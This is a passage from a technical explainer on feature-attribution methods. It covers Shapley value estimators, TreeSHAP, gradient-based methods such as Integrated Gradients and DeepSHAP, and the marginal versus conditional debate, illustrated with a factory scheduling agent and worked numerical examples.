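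KernelSHAP uses this result to estimate Shapley values for any model. It samples subsets of the features, computes the output for each subset, and solves the weighted regression. The features outside a subset are usually filled in from background data. Each output helps to estimate all the attributions. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times for two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For similar accuracy, KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders of the features did, particularly when they added a penalty on the regression's coefficients. LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values, and more sampling wouldn't fix that because LIME's weights define a different quantity.

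KernelSHAP has sampling error too, and its results also add up regardless, because the regression forces them to. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that many implementations replace the infinite weights with very large numbers, which makes the calculation numerically unstable. Filling in unknown features from other situations can also create combinations that could never occur in the factory, and taking more samples does not correct for that.

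### Exact values for tree models

Models built from decision trees don't need sampling. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether demand exceeds 8 units, and returns the number stored in the leaf at the end of the path. Many widely used models add up the results of hundreds of such trees. Because Shapley values are additive, one can calculate them for each tree separately and add them up.

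TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, does this exactly. When a question concerns an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. It tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf, instead of going through the subsets one by one. The work therefore grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than doubling with every additional feature. In 2018, the algorithm explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

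"Exact" here refers to the calculation, and the weighting of the branches is an assumption. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, note that this version of TreeSHAP, known as path-dependent, can give different values for trees that always return the same output. Take a tree that returns 1 when demand is high and stock is short, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that among 100 training situations, demand was high in 50, stock was short in 50, and both were true in 40. For a situation where both are true, demand gets 0.45 and stock 0.15 if the tree splits on demand first. If it splits on stock first, the numbers swap. A slower version that fills in unknown features from background data gives each feature 0.3 for either tree. Anyone who reports TreeSHAP values should therefore name the version.

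Completeness is a useful check for tree models because the results don't add up automatically. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses it to test tree explainers on forests up to 100 levels deep, and treats a discrepancy above 0.0001 as a sign that the calculation has failed. Wettenstein and colleagues' own algorithm is more numerically stable than the original and between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast on ordinary processors. It has replaced the original in the code of XGBoost, a popular library for tree models.

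The factory agent is a neural network, so TreeSHAP doesn't apply to it. A common workaround is to train a tree model to imitate the network and explain the tree model instead. The attributions are then exact for the tree model, but they apply to the network only as far as the two models agree, including in the mixed situations used to compute the attributions.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators for other models mostly keep KernelSHAP's regression and improve how it chooses subsets or what it fits to them. LeverageSHAP changes only the choice of subsets. *RelShap* (2026) explains that LeverageSHAP samples subsets according to how much they can influence the regression, then adjusts the weights to compensate. In practice, this means choosing every subset size equally often. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds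 that the number of evaluations KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP need grows only slightly faster than the number of features, with LeverageSHAP needing fewer extra evaluations. This slow growth explains why estimation remains possible when exact calculation is infeasible, but it doesn't give the number of evaluations needed for a particular network.

Other estimators replace the linear formula with a more flexible model. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features, which takes a lot of computation when there are many features. RegressionMSR, introduced in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), can fit a tree model to the sampled outputs, compute that model's Shapley values and use the model's remaining errors to correct them. Without the correction, the estimates might never reach the true values, even with unlimited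 samples.

Fumagalli and colleagues found that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the output for each subset of features and the output for its complement, meaning all the other features, so half of the information in the value function is irrelevant. This explains why it helps to sample each subset together with its complement, as many estimators do. It also means that two models can behave very differently between the reference and the case and still have identical attributions. In the criticality example, the mixed states have outputs of 3 and 2, but if these were 13 and 12, demand would still get 3 and buffer duration 2.

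Their estimator, OddSHAP, samples subsets in such pairs, uses a tree model to find the most important interactions, and fits only the terms that can affect the result. They compared it with other methods on eight models with 14 to 101 features, allowing about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for two of these models. The columns are on different scales, so errors can be compared only within a column.

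| Estimator | 30 features, 2,281 evaluations | 101 features, 11,126 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight models. However, both models in the table are tree-based, and RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two neural networks, which had 14 and 16 features. The factory agent is also a neural network, so it would be worth trying both methods.

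These methods fix how they sample before computing any outputs. In November, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) presented *ShapleyOG*, which uses the outputs so far to choose the next pair of subsets. It maintains a statistical model of the value function and picks the pair that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. In tests on 15 models with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest average error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. It also estimates the uncertainty of each attribution, but that estimate is only as trustworthy as the statistical model.

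Choosing the subsets takes from under a minute for 1,024 evaluations to about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger models. ShapleyOG is therefore worth using when an evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more. When an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. Rundel and colleagues also ran ShapleyOG on a model with 1,024 features, but they leave open whether its advantage persists at that scale.

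The factory network is small, so these estimators would run quickly on it. At 100 evaluations per feature and 100 background situations, explaining all 103 recorded decisions would take about 34 million runs of the network, or roughly half a minute at a million runs per second. Fischer and colleagues used DeepSHAP, a faster approximation that works through the network's layers, but they could easily have checked it against one of these estimators.

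### Recognising and reporting sampling error

Because of sampling error, repeating the calculation changes the attributions slightly, and features with similar attributions can swap places in the ranking. A planner who sees demand ranked first one day and buffer duration the next, for the same decision, may reasonably wonder whether the agent has changed.

Repeating the calculation shows the sampling error only if the random choices differ between runs. Many programs start from a fixed random seed, which makes every run identical. If a new seed changes only the choice of subsets, the repeats don't show how much the attributions depend on the background sample, so some repeats should use a new background sample too. More evaluations will help if the attributions vary mostly with the subsets, and a larger background sample will help if they vary mostly with the background.

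Sampling orders also lets us estimate the error directly. In the criticality example, demand's lead over buffer duration is 3 points in half of the orders and −1 in the other half, so the average lead is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. After 16 random orders, the standard error of the average lead is 2 / √16 = 0.5. A lead of 1 is then two standard errors from zero, which is reasonable evidence that demand ranks first. After 4 orders, the standard error is 1, as large as the lead.

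A report on Shapley values should state the estimator and its software version, how it treats unknown features, the number of evaluations, the size of the background sample and how much the attributions varied across repeated runs. If demand for product 8 gets an attribution of 0.12 and its buffer duration gets 0.10, and both vary by 0.03 from run to run, calling them tied is more honest than ranking them.

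## Attribution from gradients

Estimating Shapley values for one decision can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the factory network. Neural networks allow methods that need much less computation, because software can calculate how steeply the output rises or falls with each input. The two methods that Fischer and colleagues applied to the agent, Input × Gradient and DeepSHAP, both build on this idea.

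### The gradient and Input × Gradient

The slope of an output with respect to an input is the change in the output per unit of change in that input, for a very small change while the other inputs stay the same. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input. For criticality, the slopes are

demand: 1 / buffer duration

buffer duration: −demand / buffer duration²

For the product with a demand of 12 units and stock for 2 hours, the gradient is 0.5 for demand and −3 for stock. Another unit of demand would raise criticality by 0.5. Another hour of stock would lower criticality by 3 if the slope stayed the same, but the slope flattens as the stock grows, so criticality would only fall from 6 to 4.

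For a neural network, software finds the slopes by backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers, multiplying slopes as it goes. Training algorithms use the same procedure to adjust a network's weights. One backward pass gives all 33 slopes for the factory network and takes about as long as a few ordinary runs.

Slopes are not shares of an output, and they depend on units. The −3 for buffer duration is per hour and would be −0.05 per minute. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who work with linear models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a neural network. Input × Gradient is this product:

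demand: 12 × 0.5 = 6

buffer duration: 2 × (−3) = −6

The attributions add up to 0, although criticality is 6. With this formula, Input × Gradient gives demand and buffer duration equal and opposite attributions for every product, because doubling both leaves their ratio unchanged. A planner therefore can't tell from the attributions which of the two was more unusual.

### The two meanings of a sign

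The Shapley value of buffer duration was +2, but Input × Gradient gives −6. The Shapley value is positive because it compares the stock of 2 hours with the usual 4 hours, and this shortage raised criticality. Input × Gradient instead uses the slope, which is negative because adding stock would lower criticality.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes sensitivity, which is the effect of changing an input, from saliency, which is the effect of the actual input on the prediction. It counts gradients as measures of sensitivity and Input × Gradient as a measure of saliency. But when a feature's value is positive, Input × Gradient has the same sign as the gradient, so people easily mistake it for the effect of a change.

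All 33 inputs of the factory network are zero or positive, so a negative Input × Gradient value for a product's buffer duration means that a little more stock would make the agent less likely to choose that product. This agrees with the DeepSHAP plots despite the opposite sign. Low buffer durations have positive attributions in those plots because the shortage made the agent more likely to choose the product.

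A planner who sees "buffer duration: +2" could easily conclude that more stock makes a product more critical. A safer wording is "stock is below its usual level, which raised criticality by 2."

### Scaling and centring

Input × Gradient implicitly uses a reference of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Multiplying the slope by a feature's full value gives the change in output as the feature goes from zero to that value, if the slope is constant over that range.

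What zero means depends on how the developers prepared the data. Suppose they centre both inputs on the usual state by subtracting 4 from each. The case then has a demand of 8 and a buffer duration of −2, and the formula adds the 4s back before dividing. Criticality and its slopes are the same as before, but Input × Gradient is now

demand: 8 × 0.5 = 4

buffer duration: −2 × (−3) = 6

The attribution for buffer duration has changed from −6 to +6, although the model gives the same output in every situation. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that adding a constant to the input data can change the results of many attribution methods without affecting the model's predictions. They regard the altered attributions as incorrect. A milder reading is that the shift unintentionally moved the reference. The original attributions compare the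 case to a state of zero demand and zero stock, which makes no sense for a ratio, while the centred ones compare it to the usual state.

Changing only the unit does not change the attribution. In minutes, the buffer duration is 120 and its slope is −0.05, so the product is still −6. Fischer and colleagues list sensitivity to scaling as a weakness of Input × Gradient, but this applies only to scaling that also moves the zero point. Methods with an explicit reference can avoid this problem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a property called affine scale invariance, which means that shifting or stretching the input and the reference together, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the attributions unchanged.

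In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) tested how data preparation affects attributions, using artificial data in which they knew each feature's true contribution. They trained 200 networks for each setting and measured how well the attributions correlated with the true contributions. Most methods did well when the numerical inputs had an average of zero and each category had its own 0-or-1 input. When the numerical inputs were not centred on zero, methods with a zero reference became less accurate for nonlinear effects. Using each feature's average as the reference largely fixed this in the methods that allow a choice.

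Plain gradients correlated poorly with the contributions in every setting, but they were very good at separating features that mattered from features that didn't, so they can be useful for a first screening. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different references. However, their data contained no interactions between features, and an interaction is the only reason Shapley values and one-at-a-time resets differ in the criticality example.

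### Saturation and thresholds

The centred attributions of 4 and 6 add up to 10, twice the actual rise in criticality. Input × Gradient uses only the slopes at the explained case, where the slope for buffer duration is −3. In the usual state that slope is only −0.25, so criticality rises much less steeply over most of the path from the usual state to the case than it does at the end.

The slope at the case can also be too flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If x is 2 and the reference is 0, x has raised the output from 0 to 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so both the gradient and Input × Gradient give x an attribution of 0. Probabilities near 0 or 1 saturate in the same way, but this saturation can happen anywhere inside the network, so switching to log-odds doesn't necessarily remove it. Many networks consist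 largely of ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so their slope is zero for all negative inputs.

Input × Gradient doesn't detect saturation, because a slope of zero remains zero when multiplied by the feature's value. Shrikumar and colleagues say explicitly that the method doesn't solve this problem, but Fischer and colleagues mistakenly describe detecting saturation as a major advantage of it over the plain gradient.

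Multiplying the gradient by the input can give an attribution that jumps at a threshold. Suppose a network's output is 0 up to a demand of 10 units, then rises by 1 for each additional unit. At a demand of 9.9, the output and the attribution are both 0. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so demand gets an attribution of 10.1. A planner comparing these two nearly identical situations would see demand go from irrelevant to very important.

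### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses slopes from the whole way between the reference and the case. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line, averages each feature's slope along the line, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope for feature i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. In the criticality example, demand along the line is 4 + 8α and buffer duration is 4 − 2α. Halfway, for instance, demand is 8 units and the stock lasts 3 hours. The attributions are

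demand: 8 × ∫₀¹ 1 / (4 − 2α) dα = 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77

buffer duration: −2 × ∫₀¹ −(4 + 8α) / (4 − 2α)² dα = 5 − 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.23

The attributions add up to 5, the actual rise in criticality. Their sum equals the actual change for any continuous model with suitable slopes, because adding up all the small changes along the line gives the total change. The method also handles the saturated example correctly. The slope is 1 along half the line and 0 along the other half, so its average is 0.5, and x gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.

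Software usually can't solve the integral exactly, so it averages the slopes at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The attributions for criticality add up to 5.19, which is 4% too high, with 20 equal steps and the slope taken at the end of each. Taking the slope in the middle of each step gives 4.998. Completeness is a useful check here, unlike with sampled orders, because if the total is off, the program needs more points.

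Integrated Gradients becomes Input × Gradient on centred inputs when it uses a single step and takes the slope at the end of that step. This explains the 4 and 6. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe ordinary Input × Gradient as a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients from a reference of zero.

Other routes from the reference to the case also give attributions that sum to the change in output. Shapley values average over the routes that change one input at a time, while Integrated Gradients takes the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

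The two methods can differ much more than they do for criticality. Sundararajan and colleagues use the smaller of two numbers as an example. In a factory, this could be the number of units that can ship today, which is the smaller of demand and stock. If demand is 3, stock is 1 and the reference is zero for both, one unit ships. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole unit to stock, while Shapley values attribute half to stock and half to demand. Integrated Gradients identifies the bottleneck, and the Shapley values reflect that no unit would ship without both demand and stock. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

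### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the many steps of Integrated Gradients. It runs the network once on the reference and once on the case, and compares the activation of every neuron, which is the number the neuron passes on. For a neuron that applies a curve to a single number, the basic version, known as the Rescale rule, divides the change in the neuron's output by the change in its input. This ratio, called the multiplier, is the slope over the whole change rather than over a tiny one. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with slopes, then multiplies the result for each feature by that feature's change from the reference.

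Criticality can serve as an example if a program calculates it in the steps of a small network, as e^(ln demand − ln buffer duration), which equals demand divided by buffer duration.

| Step | Usual state | Case to explain | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln demand | 1.386 | 2.485 | 1.099 |
| −ln buffer duration | −1.386 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| e to the power of the sum | 1 | 6 | 5 |

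The last step has a multiplier of 5 / 1.792 = 2.79. Demand therefore gets 1.099 × 2.79 = 3.07, and buffer duration gets 0.693 × 2.79 = 1.93.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that always produce the same output. This happens with criticality too. If a program multiplies demand by 1 / buffer duration using the identity ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4, the Rescale rule gives exactly 3 and 2 instead of 3.07 and 1.93. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from how the program does the calculation. Integrated Gradients gives 2.77 and 2.23 either way, because slopes depend only on the function.

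DeepLIFT still needs a reference. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the reference and the rule for nonlinear steps are its only crucial settings. Lundberg and Lee introduced DeepSHAP, which replaces the single reference with background data. In practice, it applies DeepLIFT with each background situation as the reference and averages the results.

Take a background of two situations, both with a demand of 4 units, in which the stock lasts 4 hours and 1 hour. With the logarithmic version of the formula, the attributions are:

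| Reference | Demand | Buffer duration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock for 4 hours | 3.07 | 1.93 | 5 |
| Stock for 1 hour | 5.42 | −3.42 | 2 |
| Average (DeepSHAP) | 4.24 | −0.74 | 3.5 |

The average for buffer duration is negative because 2 hours of stock is short compared with 4 hours but ample compared with 1. The exact Shapley values for the same background are 4.5 and −1, so DeepSHAP is close but not exact. It can be inexact even for networks of linear layers and ReLUs with a single reference, although Sarpong and Commey consider it exact there. Such a network can compute the smaller of two numbers, and Shrikumar and colleagues show that the Rescale rule then gives the smaller number all the attribution, whereas the Shapley values are equal. Their second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to the Shapley values in such cases.

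Expected Gradients applies the same averaging to Integrated Gradients. *Neural network interpretability for forecasting of aggregated renewable generation* (Lu, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) compares the two methods on a network that predicts whether solar panels will generate more power than the local grid uses. With a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients ranked the previous hour's power use first among six features, with an average absolute attribution of 0.758. With Expected Gradients, its attribution fell to 0.079 and it ranked fourth. Power use varies little from hour to hour, so it stays close to its average, which is far from zero.

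DeepLIFT agreed closely with Integrated Gradients on this network, giving power use 0.776. The two methods agreed less on a second network, which predicts solar power. Integrated Gradients gave panel temperature an average of 147, and DeepLIFT gave it 48. DeepLIFT is therefore not always a safe substitute for Integrated Gradients, even on a small network.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the results for criticality, with the usual state as the reference except where noted.

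| Method | Demand | Buffer duration | Sum | What the method needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting one input at a time | 4 | 3 | 7 | Outputs |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 | Outputs |
| Gradient (no reference) | 0.5 per unit | −3 per hour | none | Slopes at the case |
| Input × Gradient (reference of zero) | 6 | −6 | 0 | Slopes at the case |
| Input × Gradient, centred inputs | 4 | 6 | 10 | Slopes at the case |
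| Integrated Gradients | 2.77 | 2.23 | 5 | Slopes along a line |
| DeepLIFT, logarithmic version | 3.07 | 1.93 | 5 | Activations and a rule for every layer |

The three methods that satisfy completeness all rank demand slightly ahead of buffer duration. Centred Input × Gradient reverses the ranking because it relies on the steep slope at the end.

Which method is practical often depends on access to the model. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when the model runs on someone else's server. Gradient methods need software that can differentiate the model. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP also need access to the activations inside the network, and their software must have a suitable rule for each type of layer.

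Fischer and colleagues' explanation software couldn't handle the agent's custom-built network, so they rebuilt the network in PyTorch, a common programming library, and copied the weights across. In five cases the copy made a different prediction from the original, so an attribution computed from the copy explains a choice the agent didn't make. KernelSHAP could have used the original network's outputs directly.

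Gradient methods are fast when the software supports the network. Input × Gradient takes one backward pass per decision, and Integrated Gradients takes one per point on the line. DeepSHAP takes about one per background situation, so about 100 for a background of 100. A Shapley estimator with the same background and 100 evaluations per feature would run the factory network 330,000 times.

### When gradients fail

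Gradients are useless for attributing a decision tree's output to its inputs. Take a tree that returns 1 if demand exceeds 8 units and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 8, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. If demand rose from 4 to 12, Integrated Gradients would average a series of zeros and attribute nothing to demand, although demand raised the output from 0 to 1. The attributions wouldn't add up to the change in output, which would at least reveal the error. TreeSHAP is the better choice for such models.

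A neural network has slopes even for inputs that can only take certain values, but those slopes may describe changes that can't happen. For example, among the eight inputs for the last product made, if the station last made product 5, the slope for product 8 describes a station that made product 5 and also a tiny bit of product 8. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem. Halfway between a reference in which the station last made product 8 and a case in which it last made product 5, the inputs for both products are 0.5. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its slopes there may be arbitrary.

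Input × Gradient also gives an attribution of 0 to every input whose value is 0, even if the zero is informative. When the agent switched from product 5 to product 8, product 5 had no unmet demand for the next 24 hours. That is a good reason to stop making product 5, but Input × Gradient gives this demand feature an attribution of 0. A method with a realistic reference can give it a nonzero attribution if demand for product 5 is above zero in the reference.

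Gradients can even have the wrong sign when a model solves an optimisation problem. Many companies plan production with linear programs, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Machines Explaining Linear Programs*, treated such a program as a model whose inputs are the numbers in the problem and whose output is the best achievable result. In one test, the program had to choose from seven items to maximise total value within a weight limit. One item was very valuable but too heavy to include.

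A heavier item can never make a better selection possible, so no weight should have a positive attribution. But the plain gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients all gave positive attributions to the weights of items 3 to 7. They also gave a negative attribution to the weight of the first item, which had no effect on the solution. Steinmann and colleagues trace the wrong signs to misleading gradients caused by the overweight item. An item is either in the selection or out of it, so a small change in weight usually changes nothing, and the software has to approximate the gradient. Removing items one at a time gave sensible attributions of 8 for the second item and 0 for the others.

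Steinmann and colleagues used small problems and judged the attributions by hand, so their study doesn't show how common such errors are. They also found that when a problem has several equally good solutions, the attributions can depend on which one the solver returns. Two planners who solve the same problem with different software could get different explanations.

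## Inputs that depend on each other

The calculations so far changed demand and buffer duration separately, but in the factory they don't vary independently. The demand figure excludes what the buffer already holds, so extra stock lowers demand and lengthens the buffer duration at the same time. A product with unmet demand for the next 24 hours must run out within that time, so it can't also have stock for 30 hours. Other inputs depend on each other too. Only one of the eight inputs for the last product made can be 1, and the buffer fill level rises with the stock of every product.

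Dependence between inputs matters because a Shapley value requires the model's output when some inputs are known and the rest are not. A network can't run with missing inputs, so the software has to fill them in. Suppose demand is known to be 12 units and the buffer duration is unknown. The software could fill in any buffer duration from the background data, or only those that occur when demand is 12. Because demand and buffer duration depend on each other, the two methods give different results on average. They would give the same average result if the inputs were independent.

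### Marginal and conditional value functions

The marginal value function fills in the unknown inputs from the background data regardless of the known ones:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, z_rest) over all background cases z

The conditional value function uses only the cases that agree with what is known:

v(S) = average of f(z) over the background cases z that match x on every input in S

Here x_S stands for the known values from the case being explained, and z_rest for the values of all other inputs in a background case. Many papers call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold. The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie.

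"Marginal" and "conditional" can also have other meanings. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines marginal importance as the improvement in predictions from using one feature alone, and conditional importance as the improvement from adding that feature after all the others.

To compare the two rules, suppose a product is always in one of two equally common states, a normal one (4 units, 4 hours) or the case to explain (12 units, 2 hours). Their criticalities are 1 and 6, so the mean output is 3.5, and the attributions for the second state must add up to 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 points.

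| Known inputs | States the marginal rule evaluates | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4) and (12, 2) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Demand is 12 | (12, 4) and (12, 2) | 4.5 | 6 |
| Buffer duration is 2 | (4, 2) and (12, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| Both | (12, 2) | 6 | 6 |

The marginal rule gives

demand: 1/2 × (4.5 − 3.5) + 1/2 × (6 − 4) = 1.5

buffer duration: 1/2 × (4 − 3.5) + 1/2 × (6 − 4.5) = 1

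and the conditional rule gives

each input: 1/2 × (6 − 3.5) + 1/2 × (6 − 6) = 1.25

The marginal attributions are half of the earlier 3 and 2 because only half of the background is the usual state. The other half is the case itself, which leaves no difference to explain. These attributions also rely on two states that never occur, (12, 4) and (4, 2). The conditional rule avoids those states, but its equal split does not depend on the formula. Knowing either input is enough to tell which state the product is in, so whichever input becomes known first gets all 2.5 points.

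We can add a third input, a low-stock alarm that is on in the case to explain and off in the usual state. The formula does not use it. Under the marginal rule, switching the alarm never changes the output, so the alarm gets 0 and the other two inputs keep 1.5 and 1. Under the conditional rule, any one of the three inputs is enough to identify the state, so whichever comes first in an order gets the full 2.5. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83.

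Giving credit to an alarm that the model never uses seems to break the rule that an unused feature gets zero. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a similar example and explains why it doesn't. The rule applies to the value function, and the conditional value function changes when the alarm becomes known. Janzing and colleagues find this answer unsatisfying, because people who ask for an explanation care about the model rather than the value function.

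### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over the two rules arose because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule, but their KernelSHAP software uses the marginal one. They justified this as an approximation that assumes the features are independent.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) try to improve KernelSHAP's approximation of Shapley values. They argue that features in real data are rarely independent, and that explanations that assume independence can be very wrong, even for a linear model. In one test, on a linear model with three equally correlated features, KernelSHAP was less accurate than all of their conditional methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured accuracy against exact conditional Shapley values, so the test doesn't settle whether those are the right values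 to use.

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional rule is the wrong one. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number that a program receives. Nobody in the factory can add stock without lowering the unmet demand, but a developer can feed the network any two numbers. Those numbers cause the network's output, whatever the causal relations in the factory. To measure the effect of one number, the developer has to set it and leave the others as they were, as the marginal rule does. Janzing and colleagues therefore oppose attempts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

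In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that the conditional rule also causes trouble in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that if each of a case's values occurs only once in the data, as is common with continuous measurements, knowing any one value leaves only the case itself as a match. All features then get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One can accept near matches instead, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be, and Sundararajan and Najmi see no clear way to decide that.

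The argument for the conditional rule is that some models can give meaningless outputs in impossible states. The criticality formula returns a sensible 3 for 12 units and 4 hours, even if that state never occurs, but a neural network might return anything, because its training data contained nothing similar. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this "garbage-in-garbage-out" in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* and consider it the clearest reason to avoid the marginal rule.

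They tested this on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In an ordinary case, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of cases that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite number. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give those five features the largest attributions. The marginal attributions failed for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise, and for two-thirds when there was more. The conditional attributions failed far less often. The marginal method fills in features from other cases, which mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 and so creates new outliers during the calculation.

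Frye and colleagues also object that the marginal rule can explain two models differently even though they always agree on real data. The two-state example shows this. Take these formulas:

demand formula: 0.625 × demand − 1.5

stock formula: 11 − 2.5 × buffer duration

The demand formula and the stock formula both return 1 in the usual state and 6 in the case to explain, as criticality does. The marginal rule assigns all 2.5 points to demand for the demand formula and to buffer duration for the stock formula. The conditional rule gives demand and buffer duration 1.25 points each for both formulas and for criticality.

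Whether this counts against the marginal rule depends on what one wants to know. The three formulas are interchangeable for planning production, so explaining them differently may seem arbitrary. But if the stock counter breaks and reports 4 hours of stock when the buffer holds enough for 2, the demand formula still returns 6 and the stock formula returns 1. A broken counter also shows that the network can receive a state that is impossible in the factory.

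Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application, and illustrate this with two experiments. In the first, loan applicants want to reduce their predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset them to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because in the linear model they used, a feature's marginal attribution equals the change in output when that feature is reset to its average.

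The other experiment looked for genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, but simulated the response from 40 randomly chosen genes so that they knew which genes affected it. They trained a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited relevant genes that the model did not use.

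Spreading the credit among correlated features doesn't require the conditional rule. An elastic net, a linear model that shares its weights among these features, did about as well with marginal attributions. It trained in seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

The choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values remains disputed. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves the marginal one aside, while *RelShap* notes that the most widely used software still fills in features as if they were independent.

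### Causal variants

Both rules ignore the direction of a dependence. Causal Shapley values, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, account for this direction with a diagram of which features affect which. According to *RelShap*, they treat a known feature as one that somebody has set, as the marginal rule does, but they also let setting it change the features it affects.

Suppose stock affects demand, because the factory's software subtracts stock when it calculates demand. Setting the buffer duration to 2 hours then changes demand to 12, and criticality is 6. Setting demand to 12 leaves the buffer duration at 4 or 2 hours with equal probability, so the average criticality is 4.5. The attributions are

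demand: 1/2 × (4.5 − 3.5) + 1/2 × (6 − 6) = 0.5

buffer duration: 1/2 × (6 − 3.5) + 1/2 × (6 − 4.5) = 2

Another method, asymmetric Shapley values, keeps the conditional rule but allows only subsets that fit the causal structure, as *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) explains. In the example, the buffer duration must always become known before demand. Because it reveals the state, it gets all 2.5 points and demand gets none. If the features were independent, the restriction would be pointless because there would be no causal order to follow.

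| Rule | Demand | Buffer duration |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Causal, with stock affecting demand | 0.5 | 2 |
| Asymmetric, with stock before demand | 0 | 2.5 |

The causal variants suit a planner who wants to trace a problem back to its origin, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues more generally that measuring feature importance needs causal context. But the attributions are only as reliable as the causal diagram, because a different arrow would produce different attributions from the same formula and data. Even here, the arrow from stock to demand is a simplification, since both inputs also depend on what the final stations have scheduled.

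### Choosing a rule

The marginal rule is better for debugging a model, because a developer wants to know which inputs the network uses. Crediting an alarm that the network ignores would send the developer looking in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues also recommend being true to the model in most applications, since the goal is usually to explain the model.

The conditional rule is better for learning about the world, because it measures how informative a feature is. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use, in which ten yes-or-no answers are used to predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The conditional attributions of a single model agreed with these gains.

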